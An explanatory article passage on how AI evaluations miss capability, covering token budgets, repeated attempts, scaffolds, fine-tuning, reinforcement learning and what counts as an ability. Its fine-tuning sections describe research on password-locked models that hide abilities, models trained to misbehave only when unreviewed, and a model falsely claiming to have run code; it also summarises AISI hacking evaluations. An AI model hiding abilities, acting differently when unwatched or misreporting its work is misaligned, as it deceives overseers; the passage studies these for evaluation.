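The table compares scores at the top of the usual range of published budgets with scores at the largest budget tested. All scores are averages over the six models and both kinds of run. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens.

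| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half more problems solved. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread between models was nearly as large as the average gain.

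TerminalBench's small gain is misleading in another way, because the budget rose by only 37% and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench is the clearest case of more tokens not helping, since a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post on the same research, suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. That fits HealthBench, where the models had no tools and little to check their advice against. It does not fully explain Humanity's Last Exam, where they also had no tools but gained 8.3 points even without feedback on whether their answers were right.

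A token budget is comparable to incubation time. A short run can miss a solution the model would have reached with more tokens, just as a plate discarded after one week misses colonies that would have appeared in the third week.

### Which budget is the standard one?

AISI's July post reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, much more than the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points in the June study.

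Most of the discrepancy comes from the starting point. TerminalBench's published rules limit time and SWE-Bench Pro's limit turns, the number of times a model may act, but neither set states a token limit. McFadyen and colleagues therefore checked how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached those limits. The totals ranged from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from about 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The June study measured gains from the top of each range, while the July post started near the bottom.

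For TerminalBench, the lower starting point is more realistic. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to 3.3 hours, the longest time allowed for any task, but the median limit is 15 minutes. For SWE-Bench Pro, either starting point is defensible, because the paper that introduced the benchmark allowed 50 turns and a later public leaderboard allows up to 250.

The two publications also seem to use different units, and the July post's figures are probably relative increases. The post reports a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, but neither benchmark of that kind gained more than 12 percentage points in the June study. The six models averaged about 66% on the two software benchmarks at the largest budgets, so a relative rise of 25% would take them from about 53% to 66%, or 13 points.

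The measured gap for the same models on the same software tasks can thus be about one point or about 13, depending on which protocol counts as standard. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 gave no token limit, so there is often no stated standard to start from. Standards also change quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that runs FrontierMath tests, allowed 100,000 tokens per problem in early 2025 and 1 million by that November.

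### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

The effect of budget is easiest to see in AISI's hacking tests. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI summarises the results as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes with a given reliability. The figures here use a reliability of 80%.

The best models in AISI's July analysis had a time horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

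Tasks that take people longer generally need more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and found that the two rose together. Because AISI used the most efficient success on each task, wasteful runs are unlikely to explain the pattern.

Suppose every task takes 1 million tokens for each hour an expert would spend on it. With a cap of 2.5 million, a model would have enough tokens for tasks of up to two and a half hours but would fail every longer one, however capable it was. Its measured time horizon would reflect the cap rather than its ability.

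Real models have limits other than tokens. With 20 times the budget, their time horizon rose only about sevenfold. Some long tasks may have been too hard for the models at any budget AISI tried, or may have needed more tokens than their length suggests.

The 14-hour figure is also less certain than the two-hour one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, in May 2026 the longest task in the suite took experts 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation from a fitted curve.

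The cap of 2.5 million tokens lowered one model's score on those six tasks but not another's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under the cap, so the tasks were too easy to show how much more it could do. AISI kept the cap partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon, and partly to keep its results comparable over time. It acknowledged that capped results understated what models could do.

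The token budget can change how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens, so a low cap understates their advantage over older ones. For models released in the year before the July post, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

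The Last Ones, one of the two hacking benchmarks in the June study, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates it would take an expert about 20 hours. No model in the July analysis completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% on this attack and a shorter one against an industrial control system, with no sign of levelling off.

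Large budgets used to make less difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, notes that many earlier models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 onward could use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of the tasks in that experiment were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

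Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points but cost twice as much as the one before. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, five runs at each of the 71 short hacking tasks in the June study would cost about $3,550 per model. Harder tests cost more, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

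The models in these comparisons are no longer the strongest, so the July time horizons do not describe the best models now available. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved the institute's hardest simulated attack in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

### More than one attempt

A model can give different answers to the same question because it usually chooses each token partly at random. Suppose it has a 5% chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails all 20 tries is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

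That gain is useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer. Software can automatically check a program against a set of tests, or a proof written in Lean. If nobody can tell which of the 20 answers is right, picking one at random still succeeds only 5% of the time.

The tries must also be independent. Suppose a model scores 5% on a single try at a benchmark of 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance at every task, it should solve about 64 of them in 20 tries. If it always solves the same five tasks and never the other 95, it will still solve only five.

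Real benchmarks fall in between. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 41.7% with the long run to 60.6% with the shorter ones. If every question had been equally hard, ten independent runs would have reached about 90%, even with half the long run's chance of success on each. Many of the failures must therefore have been on questions that the models repeatedly got wrong.

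Dividing the budget into shorter runs added less than three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, presumably because the short runs ended before the models could finish.

Models can also try again within a single run, with their earlier work still available. Between the first answer and the best one, average success rose most on Humanity's Last Exam (17.3 points) and least on FrontierMath (6.4 points). The gain was about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and about 10 on TerminalBench. For HealthBench, the researchers counted any response above the median score as a success.

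Telling the model whether its answer was right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further attempts added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. The larger gain partly reflects this outside help. The researchers had removed multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying each option in turn.

SWE-Bench Pro's 0.3-point gain measures only the benefit of tokens beyond 16 million, because McFadyen and colleagues allowed repeated answers even when calculating the score at the usual budget. Published tests of that benchmark generally accept one answer, and a tester who had accepted only the first would have reported a score about 14 points below the best result.

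Most of that difference remained when the models weren't told whether they were right, as they still gained 12.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro. They tended to keep a correct solution once they found one, so counting only the last answer did not lower the score. On HealthBench, however, they often followed a good response with a worse one.

Some tasks only have to succeed once, and success is obvious when it happens. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and five attempts would all fail about 17% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after one failure would probably have wrongly concluded that the model could not carry out the attack.

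### When to start again

Once a run is long enough for the model to make progress, a tester has to decide whether to continue it or use the remaining tokens on a fresh attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice on 14 problems with no known best solution, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. Each solution received a numerical score, so the researchers could follow a model's progress for up to 100 million tokens.

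They compared solutions with Elo ratings, which chess players use. A player with a lead of d rating points has this expected score against an opponent, counting a draw as half a win:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose one tester makes n independent attempts at a problem and another makes m. If no attempts tie, the best of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that the first tester made it is n ÷ (n + m). Setting this equal to the Elo expected score gives a rating difference of d = 400 × log₁₀(n ÷ m). Making ten times as many attempts therefore gives a tester a 400-point advantage, whatever the problem.

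The researchers used that figure as a benchmark for four commercial coding agents, which are models with scaffolds for working on a computer. All four kept improving up to 100 million tokens. At first, some gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing was better than starting again. By the end, all four were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase on average.

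On one packing problem, three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones. The 264-point lead implies that the three sessions would produce a better result than the single session about four times in five.

On programming contest problems, the agents levelled off within about a day, while the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. The agents therefore still had room to improve when they slowed down. More tokens can show what a model does in a longer run, but they do not remove every limit on what it can achieve.

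### Do benchmarks miss 82% of performance?

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) make a much more dramatic claim in the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier*: "Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance". They gave 21 models ten tries at each question in 16 benchmarks, then calculated the score from always choosing the best of the 210 answers to each question.

The 82% refers to a reduction in errors. The top model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average, and the best of the 210 answers scored 95.2%, which is 12.8 points higher. Single answers from the top models therefore already achieved about 87% of the higher score.

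Even the reduction in error depends on how it is averaged. The average error fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%. Fowler and colleagues got 82% by calculating the reduction for each benchmark separately and averaging the results. Their method counts a rise in score from 97.4% to 100% on one set of Python problems as a 100% reduction in error, but a much larger rise on BigCodeBench, from 35.8% to 77.5%, as only a 65% reduction.

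The comparison is also of little use for judging what a standard test misses in any one model. About half of the gain, from 82.4% to 88.8%, came from knowing which model was most likely to answer each question correctly. The rest came from choosing among actual answers with a judge that made no mistakes and cost nothing, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge. Even with a free judge, producing all 210 answers cost about 55 times as much as one answer from the top model.

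Such a judge can also make lucky guesses look like ability. One of the benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, whose questions normally have four options. If 21 models each guessed at random, at least one would be right on 99.8% of the questions, and a perfect judge would pick that answer every time. Fowler and colleagues report a score of 100% on this benchmark with one try per model. The models were certainly not all guessing, since the best scored 94% alone, but the six-point gain from combining them is weak evidence of further ability.

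The results are more informative for programming, where random guesses almost never work and automatic tests can often replace the judge. A company with access to all 21 models could obtain some of those gains. Those gains would show what the company could do with all the models together, not how much a test understates the abilities of any one.

### One model in three scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured the effect of the scaffold by testing five models on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that may require searching the web, reading files or running calculations. The comparison used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question. Starace published the hypotheses and the plan before collecting the data.

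The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. In another, the same model plays three separate roles, which are to plan, act and review progress. In the last, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out.

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions. A software fault interrupted many of the Anthropic models' attempts, so Starace calculated the results twice, once counting those attempts as failures and once leaving them out.

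| Model | Interrupted attempts counted as failures | Interrupted attempts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Opus showed the largest difference, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. Leaving out the interrupted attempts is reasonable because the fault was in the connection to Anthropic's service, not in the model's work. But the fault affected attempts that fetched web pages, so the remaining attempts may not be fully representative.

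Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. On the harder questions, Opus was the most capable of the three Anthropic models and, excluding interrupted attempts, also the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold. GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive. Neither result supports a general rule that the choice of scaffold is unimportant for better models.

The 28 points cannot be attributed to the structure of the scaffold alone, because the tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct mix the effects of structure and tools. The two scaffolds with identical tools helped Opus about equally, multiplying its odds of success over both levels of difficulty by 3.3 and 3.6 compared with ReAct, so much of the improvement could have come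 from the tools. Testing ReAct with the same search tool and editor would separate the two effects.

Haiku's results are better evidence that a scaffold's structure matters. With the same tools, Haiku scored only 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to plan everything in advance, clearly worse than with the three-role scaffold. An elaborate scaffold can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

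More tool calls and tokens did not guarantee better results either. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about nine for the three-role scaffold and six for the one that planned in advance. ReAct also generally used the most tokens, yet Opus did worst with it, so a larger budget would not necessarily have made up for unsuitable tools or poorly organised work.

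## Does further training reveal an ability or create it?

A larger budget or a better scaffold doesn't change a model's parameters, so any new success comes from the same model that failed before. Fine-tuning does change them. Suppose a model fails a chemistry test, trains on chemistry questions and then passes. We can't tell from the two scores whether it already knew the chemistry and learned only how to answer this kind of question, or learned the chemistry from the training.

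Training can create abilities, since a language model starts as random numbers and gets every ability it has from training. Testers want to know how much a particular round of fine-tuning added.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a working definition of a capability. A model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task well, and a prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. By this definition, success after fine-tuning is only indirect evidence that the original model had the ability.

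Evidence that a model already had an ability is stronger when the intervention used to reveal it can add less to the model. A written prompt leaves the model unchanged, and testers can read it to see whether it contains the answer. A soft prompt also leaves the model unchanged, but it consists of numbers that nobody can read. Training a small share of the parameters changes the model slightly. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter and, with enough data, can teach the model things it never knew.

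### Soft prompts and conditional distance

A language model converts each token of text into a list of numbers before processing it. To make a soft prompt, a tester inserts lists of numbers that don't come from any text and adjusts them step by step until the model does better on the task. Developers use the same method to train models, but here the model's own parameters stay fixed.

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses this to measure how far a model is from a behaviour. The conditional distance is the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the model to a chosen standard:

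C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

L(n) is the model's loss with n soft tokens, and T is the highest loss the tester will accept. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct output. Few of the tasks had a natural threshold, so Nordby mostly looked for the point where extra soft tokens stopped helping.

A Pythia model with 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards, needed very few soft tokens to repeat a one-token string. The loss was 19.1 with no soft prompt, 1.81 with one soft token and 0.0004 with four. Predicting the moves in chess games took many more. The loss fell from 2.99 to 1.31 with 16 soft tokens and to 0.99 with 512, where it levelled off. Even the model with the lowest chess loss struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the soft prompts mostly improved surface features, such as how the moves were written, and that the models had little ability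 to play.

Nordby also used soft prompts to help the same model predict ordinary text from its original training data, but the loss did not fall below its starting value of 3.41. This was expected, because the model had already trained heavily on this task.

A long distance is harder to interpret than a short one. Each soft token for this model is a list of 512 numbers, so a 512-token prompt contains about 262,000 numbers, all tuned on chess games. Those numbers could hold a lot of chess knowledge, and a tester can't inspect the prompt to see whether it supplies the ability instead of revealing it. The measured distance may also be too long, because the tuning can miss a shorter prompt that would have worked. Nordby had too little computing power to finish training most of the prompts.

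### Changing a few parameters

Nordby avoided adapters, small sets of added numbers that adjust a model's existing parameters, because they change how the model works and might add new abilities. However, a very small change can add little new ability.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each parameter is 32 bits, 100 of them hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. A broad skill could hardly fit in that space, so most of what was needed must already have been in the model. The 95% figure is weaker evidence, because 10,000 parameters could hold 40,000 bytes.

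In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues applied a similar idea to behaviours a model is capable of but rarely shows. They made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B, an open model. One model in each pair learned to misbehave, for instance by leaving out obvious risks, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The other, the control, always behaved well. Ten standard tricks for provoking bad behaviour worked about as often on the controls as on the models that had learned to misbehave.

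The researchers then trained both models in each pair on open examples of the misbehaviour, changing only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster. Changing too few parameters taught the misbehaviour to neither model, and changing too many taught it to both.

The method also worked on a model the researchers had not tampered with. A large search by another team had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of all three behaviours. With 5% of an adapter's parameters, the model falsely claimed to have run code 64% as often as with the whole adapter, and showed neither of the other behaviours.

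These results concern what a model tends to do, so they support a similar test for abilities only by analogy. Kane and colleagues also did not establish how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour. To use the method, a tester needs examples of the behaviour and something to compare the model with.

### Counting what the training added

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring in bits how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of p has a loss of −log₂ p bits. The loss is zero if the model is certain of the correct answer, 1 bit if p is 1/2, and 3 bits if p is 1/8.

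The tester goes through n training examples, recording the cost of each before the model trains on it, and adds up the costs. When training has finished, the tester measures L, the average cost of new examples of the same kind. The excess description length is:

EDL = total cost of the n training examples − n × L

The subtraction removes whatever the model never learns to predict. If the answers are coin flips, encoding 100 training examples takes 100 bits, but each new example still takes 1 bit after training, so the EDL is zero. The model may have memorised all 100 flips, but that does not help it predict the next one.

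Now suppose a model can already translate words into eight languages, but nothing indicates which one the tester wants. The model assigns each language equal probability, so the first example takes 3 bits to encode. If that example identifies the language, the rest take no additional bits.

Suppose instead that a task depends on 50 unrelated facts the model lacks. Each example reveals one fact at random, and a fact costs 10 bits the first time and nothing after that. This is a simplified version of one of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, which they base on the problem of collecting a full set of coupons. A learner needs about 225 examples on average to see all 50 facts. The expected EDL per example in the two cases is:

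| Training examples | Choosing a known language (bits) | Learning 50 new facts (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 1.0 |

The first model absorbs 3 bits in total and the second about 500. The figure falls from the start for the known languages but rises at first for the new facts, because a model that has learned one fact in 50 does hardly better on new questions than it did before. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign that training is drawing out an existing ability, and an early rise as a sign that it is teaching a new one.

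Their strongest evidence comes from models they first taught a skill such as multiplication. This earlier training cut the information needed to learn a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching a new ability to that of drawing out an existing one. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, found that a few bits from a single example could often unlock much of a model's best performance.

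A small number of bits does not prove that an ability was already there. A model can learn a four-digit door code it has never seen from only about 13 bits. The count has to be compared with how much information the skill should require, which is easier to judge for a door code than for chemistry. Learning the answer format can also produce an early fall that looks like drawing out an existing ability. The measure also depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues have not extended it to reinforcement learning.

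Real cases may not divide neatly into revealing an ability and creating one. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied models too weak to beat chance on a benchmark when given a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning brought some of them above chance, and more training data did the same for still weaker models. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes a mathematics dataset that kept improving models up to 14.3 million examples, although most of the gain came early. The first examples may mainly have drawn out existing abilities and later examples taught new ones, but a smoothly rising score doesn't show where one stopped and the other began.

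### Abilities hidden on purpose

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by hiding an ability they know a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues did so in 2024 by training models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. For programming, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker one whenever the password was missing. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning the model without the password.

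On tasks with long answers, such as programs or mathematical solutions, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so it must have uncovered an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer conveys so little information. Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked others, even when those had different passwords.

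Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations. Rewarding the locked model for correct answers recovered most of its programming ability but worked poorly in mathematics, where it imitated a model so weak that there was rarely a correct solution to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden by accident may be harder to recover. They trained their models to do the tasks well when given the password, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to recover. In a small test with artificial tasks, models that had been locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

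Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tested the methods on models they had locked using a new technique. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. According to their own summary, only fine-tuning worked for writing code. So the failure of every prompt they tried did not show that the ability was missing.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

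Developers often train reasoning models by having them attempt problems whose answers a program can check, then making the steps in successful attempts more probable. This form of reinforcement learning greatly improves scores, but since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether it gives a model new reasoning ability or makes it use the ability it already has more reliably.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to hundreds of attempts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained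 version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good solutions more frequent but had added no new ones and had lost some.

A model that makes many attempts is also more likely to guess the right answer by luck. The answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition that these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's reasoning on the AIME problems it seldom solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. With enough attempts, the original model also overtook the further-trained one on programming problems, where lucky guesses are rare.

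*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover in an experiment that cost about three dollars. Training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score with one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated why reinforcement learning had raised a small model's single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the original model to begin with that word, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2%, so about a third of the gain required no training.

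The researchers then had the original model write each solution, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet the score reached 18.4%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

The training could have added a lot even though the share of borrowed tokens was small, just as a grandmaster who chose two of a beginner's 50 moves could decide the game. When Zhang and colleagues used the original model's first choice at the points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%, so the trained model's choices mattered. They also tried a sampling method that favours responses the original model was already likely to produce. It brought no consistent gain on AIME, which suggests that reinforcement learning does more than make those responses more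 likely.

The way the training works helps to explain why it might fail to add abilities. A common method has the model try each problem several times and gives each attempt this score:

Advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training shifts the model towards the successes. If all eight fail, every attempt's reward equals the average, so every attempt scores zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains that the model then learns nothing, however long training lasts.

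Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this obstacle. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average score at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points.

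This shows that training can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts, but not that reinforcement learning alone did it. The demonstrations came from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can add new reasoning. But 20 solutions per round is very little teaching, so the original model may already have been able to produce some of the "new" solutions, just too rarely for them to appear in 256 attempts.

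*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning increased the share of problems a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts when its earlier training had barely covered the task and the practice problems were just within its reach. The share did not increase when the model already knew the material well, as most models do with standard mathematics and programming.

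The evidence best fits the explanation that, for ordinary mathematics problems and small models, further training mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. But greater reliability can amount to a new ability on long tasks. If a task takes 200 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes 13% of the time. The original model could do each step, but testers would almost certainly never have seen it complete the task.

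### Genetic change in cultured microbes

Microbiologists face a similar problem when a microbe grows after many failures, because the colony may come from a mutant. *E. coli* makes roughly one new mutation for every thousand copies of its genome. After the 20 doublings that produce a colony of a million cells, a typical cell has only about a 2% chance of carrying a new mutation, and that mutation probably doesn't affect its growth. Mutation is therefore too rare to explain why half the cells in a sample form colonies, but it could easily explain three colonies from ten million cells. Long cultivation, as in Morrison and colleagues' device, raises the risk that a colony comes from a mutant, because any mutant that grows faster on the medium will spread.

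Researchers can check whether they have grown the original organism or a mutant by comparing the isolate's whole genome with DNA taken directly from the soil or water. Comparing the 16S gene is not enough, because a mutant would usually have the same one. If DNA from the sample matches the isolate throughout, the isolate is the original organism. If the isolate has a mutation that the sample lacks, researchers can restore the original version of the gene and see whether the cells still grow.

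Even this test can be ambiguous. Wild populations vary, as the hundreds of subpopulations of *Prochlorococcus* show, so a mismatch may mean the researchers grew a rare natural strain. The genomes they piece together from environmental DNA also often have gaps, and the important difference may be in one of them.

A developer who fine-tunes a model has a better record of what changed than any microbiologist, because the developer has an exact copy of the original and a full list of the changed weights. But the weights change whether training reveals an ability or creates one, and nobody can yet tell from them which has happened. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparing a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning can reveal what the training was about. If the training was about chemistry,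 the comparison would identify that subject without showing how much chemistry the model knew beforehand.

A clearer test is to go back to the original model and try to get the same result without changing its parameters, using a short soft prompt, a forced first word or several hundred attempts. If the model succeeds more often than luck would explain, it had the ability before the fine-tuning. If it fails, the ability may be new, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Outside testers of commercial models usually can't try soft prompts, because they have no access to the parameters.

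## Can the abilities that a test misses be counted?

Changing a test's conditions can show that it missed a particular ability, but not how many others it missed. Microbiologists could calculate that a median of 0.5% of cells formed colonies because they could count the total under a microscope, whether or not the cells grew. To calculate a similar percentage for a model, a tester would have to decide what counts as one ability and then find a way to count all the model's abilities that does not depend on how it performs.

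### What counts as one ability?

Cells are separate objects, so two careful microscopists should get about the same count from the same filter. Abilities have no such boundaries, so the count depends on how the person counting divides them. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers correctly when neither column requires a carry, and always fails otherwise. If adding two-digit numbers is one ability, the model lacks it and scores 0%. If adding with carrying and adding without carrying are two abilities, the model has one of them and scores 50%. If each of the 8,100 possible sums is an ability, the model has 1,980 of them and scores 24%.

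*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over a "slice", a group of test items with similar conditions. This guards against reading too much into a single failure, which might come from ambiguous wording or a marking error. But the number of capabilities then depends on how the items are divided into slices. The number of species also depends on a convention, the 97% cutoff for the 16S gene, but Razumov could count cells without defining a species.

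Researchers also have to choose how reliably a model must succeed to count as having an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that a model has almost no chance of solving within a computing budget from those it solves reliably. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts counts as having the ability if the threshold is 1%, but not if it is 50%.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability more strictly, as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. Capability in this sense is easy to measure, but a test cannot miss any of it, because a different protocol measures a different capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) allows for missed abilities by distinguishing latent capabilities, which prompting or adjustments to a model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training.

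### What happens when a model tries

Some philosophers hold that a person can do something, such as swim, if she would do it were she to try. Others have adapted this account to language models. They propose that a model has an ability if there are background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of choosing tokens, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model counts as trying if the best explanation of its output is that it is performing the task, so trying does not require intention.

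Testers can check whether a model is trying to solve a problem by changing the question. Suppose a prompt reads, "Answer 42 whatever I ask. What is 17 + 25?" The model answers 42, which is correct. If the tester changes 17 to 18 and the answer stays at 42, the model was following the instruction rather than adding. But changing "+" to "plus" should make no difference to a model that is adding. Changing the question also helps to rule out memorised answers, because a model that has only memorised answers will fail on new questions.

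The conditional account deals sensibly with refusals. In the earlier example of a model that refused 40 of 100 chemistry questions, a tester using this account would score it only on the 60 it tried, giving it 80% instead of 48%. But if the model had refused 99 questions and answered one correctly, it would score 100% on almost no evidence.

A deeper objection is that someone may be unable to try. A man with a severe fear of spiders might succeed in picking one up if he tried, yet be unable to make himself try. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) examines why this point, the Lehrer–Chisholm objection, is so powerful against accounts of ability based on trying. For a model, the equivalent would be a refusal that no prompt could overcome. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to say that it could do the task.

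The account also can't supply a total, because it only tells a tester how to judge one named ability.

### Competence and what gets in its way

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily suspect a model of succeeding without competence, as a student might by cheating, but seldom consider that it may have failed despite competence, as a student might because of nerves. They call influences "auxiliary factors" if they lower performance but are not part of the competence being tested.

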